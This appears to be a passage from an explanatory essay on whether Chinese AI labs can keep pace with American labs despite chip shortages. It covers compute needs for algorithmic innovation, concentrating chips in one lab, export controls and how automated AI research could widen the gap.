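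Secrecy gives the leaders another advantage. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. DeepSeek still publishes its methods, so American labs can copy them, while Chinese labs have to rediscover what American labs keep secret. So if the sharing in the second step of the argument is not equal, it favours the leaders.

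### Whether new ideas need many chips

A lab could overcome a shortage of chips by inventing better methods than its rivals, if inventing them doesn't take many chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, and estimates how much compute the original researchers used for each.

Many of the innovations had needed very little compute. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could do in a little over a day at 40% utilisation. A quarter of the innovations were faster ways to do the same calculation, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to test them. About half would have been possible with only eight H100s. Barnett concluded that limits on compute wouldn't dramatically slow the discovery of new methods, and that US export controls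 probably wouldn't either. His conclusion is more believable because it is inconvenient for him, as he favours slowing AI development.

But he could count only the experiments in the published papers, so his totals leave out failed ideas, later tests at full scale, and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Llama 3 and V3 are also old models now, and the compute used to develop a typical innovation has been more than doubling each year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, which is roughly a month of computing on those chips at 40% utilisation. A Chinese company with 10,000 H200s could run about ten such experiments at once, while a lab with a million chips could run a thousand.

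Small experiments can also mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many methods look good at small scale but not at large scale. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method like the transformer may look unremarkable until someone tests it in a large model. In 2024, OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research compute as on the final training runs of its released models, which suggests that it considers large experiments worth the money.

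Chinese labs have many good researchers, so it matters whether researchers can make up for missing chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. A high value means one input can easily replace the other, and a value near zero means extra researchers are of little use without extra chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from data on frontier labs and got opposite results from two models. In their basic model, researchers and compute could easily replace each other. When they accounted for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments close to the size of frontier models, the elasticity fell to about zero.

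Both results rest on thin data, so they can't settle the question. Barnett's examples suggest that researchers can substitute for chips in some kinds of work, such as finding a faster way to do a known calculation. DeepSeek has done a lot of this. But finding out how a new training method works in a very large model still seems to require training one.

### Enough chips for one lab

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued that China might not need as many chips as the United States if it gave most of its chips to a single lab. It projected that the US would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. Harithas thought these totals mattered less than whether China could gather enough chips for one lab to match the leading American training runs. He judged that China could already build clusters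 of 100,000 GPUs, and probably clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 as American labs reached that size.

His count overstates China's position, because 1.9 million of the Chinese chips were H20s or similar models. If all of these were H20s, they would have equalled fewer than 300,000 H100s. Still, 100,000 H100-equivalents looks realistic, since Huawei's Horinger data centre alone had about 81,000 in August 2026.

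One training run isn't enough to keep a lab at the frontier, though. Suppose a Chinese lab does one final training run a year, using 100,000 H100s for 90 days. If final runs take 10 to 23% of its research compute, as they did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, it needs the equivalent of about 110,000 to 250,000 H100s year-round for research. If it uses as much again to serve customers, the total is roughly 200,000 to 500,000.

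China could supply that much. ChinaTalk estimates that the country has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, so one favoured lab would need between a ninth and just over a quarter of them. But other companies own most of those chips and use them for their own businesses, and many are scattered or hard to combine. The government would have to take computing power away from some of China's largest companies. So far it has divided its scarcest chips among several companies, allowing them about 10,000 H200s each.

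Harithas expected that giving one lab most of China's chips would eventually stop working, because a single frontier model might need millions of GPUs by 2030. If the computing power used for training grew fivefold a year, a lab that trains its largest model on 100,000 H100s today would need 2.5 million in two years, which is more computing power than ChinaTalk estimates there is inside China. Better chips and longer runs would reduce the number needed, and American labs may not keep up that pace. Even so, concentrating chips in one lab would probably let China keep up for a few years at most, unless its supply grew much faster.

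Chinese developers have described how hard it is to work with too few chips. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research on its next models. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said at the same event that the gap with the United States might be widening.

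Both men had a reason to stress the shortage, because their companies wanted more chips. The measured lag seems to have shrunk over the next six months, partly because of Z.ai's own models. That doesn't contradict Lin, since a lab can narrow the gap without overtaking the leader.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, is more optimistic about China's chances. It argues that labs increasingly improve their models through better algorithms, and that Chinese labs are adapting to their hardware limits. It cites DeepSeek's cheap, competitive models and widespread smuggling, and concludes that controls on chips alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI.

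The examples show that a lab can build very good models with limited chips, but not that it can overtake a lab with ten times as many. Chatham House makes a stronger argument when it says that countries also compete over how widely and productively they use AI. For example, a bank that wants to sort its documents may gain nothing from a model eight months newer.

Pilz and colleagues make the same point about tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits almost perfectly since the early 2000s, so the leader can barely improve and everyone else can catch up. In direct contests, such as automated trading, even a small lead can be worth a lot. Hacking and defending computer networks is also a direct contest, so a lag of a few months could matter a great deal there.

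### AI systems that do AI research

If AI systems take over more of the research, a lab will be able to add researchers by adding chips, a possibility Pilz and colleagues raised in 2023. A company with many chips could run many automated researchers. These systems might find more efficient methods, which would let the same chips run even more automated researchers.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains when this process would speed up. Each improvement makes the AI researchers more productive, but the next one is usually harder to find. Progress accelerates if doubling the total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the methods, and fades if it less than doubles it. Past data from three areas of AI research suggest that efficiency doubled 1.2 to 1.9 times for each doubling of research effort, which would permit acceleration. But the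 data come from a period when labs were also adding compute rapidly. If larger training runs caused much of the improvement, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, research effort contributed less and the true figure is lower.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several compute shortages that could slow recursive self-improvement. Labs could lack the compute to run experiments, to run the AI systems that do the research, or to train better ones. Adding more of these systems won't help much if they all have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour could replace human researchers, but it leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it can't show whether these shortages would stop the acceleration.

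A lab with more chips would have an advantage whether AI systems doing research can make progress mostly by thinking or depend on experiments, because it could run more of those systems and more experiments.

Suppose automation doubled the leader's yearly algorithmic gain from sixfold to twelvefold while the follower's stayed at sixfold. If the leader had ten times as many chips and both labs' compute grew fivefold a year, the lag would start at about 8 months and grow by roughly two and a half months each year.

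Chinese labs could keep improving by automating their own research with open-weight models, and more efficient methods would let them run more AI researchers on the same chips. They would also learn from whatever the leading lab published or released. But an American lab might keep its best research model for its own use, and Chinese labs then couldn't distil it.
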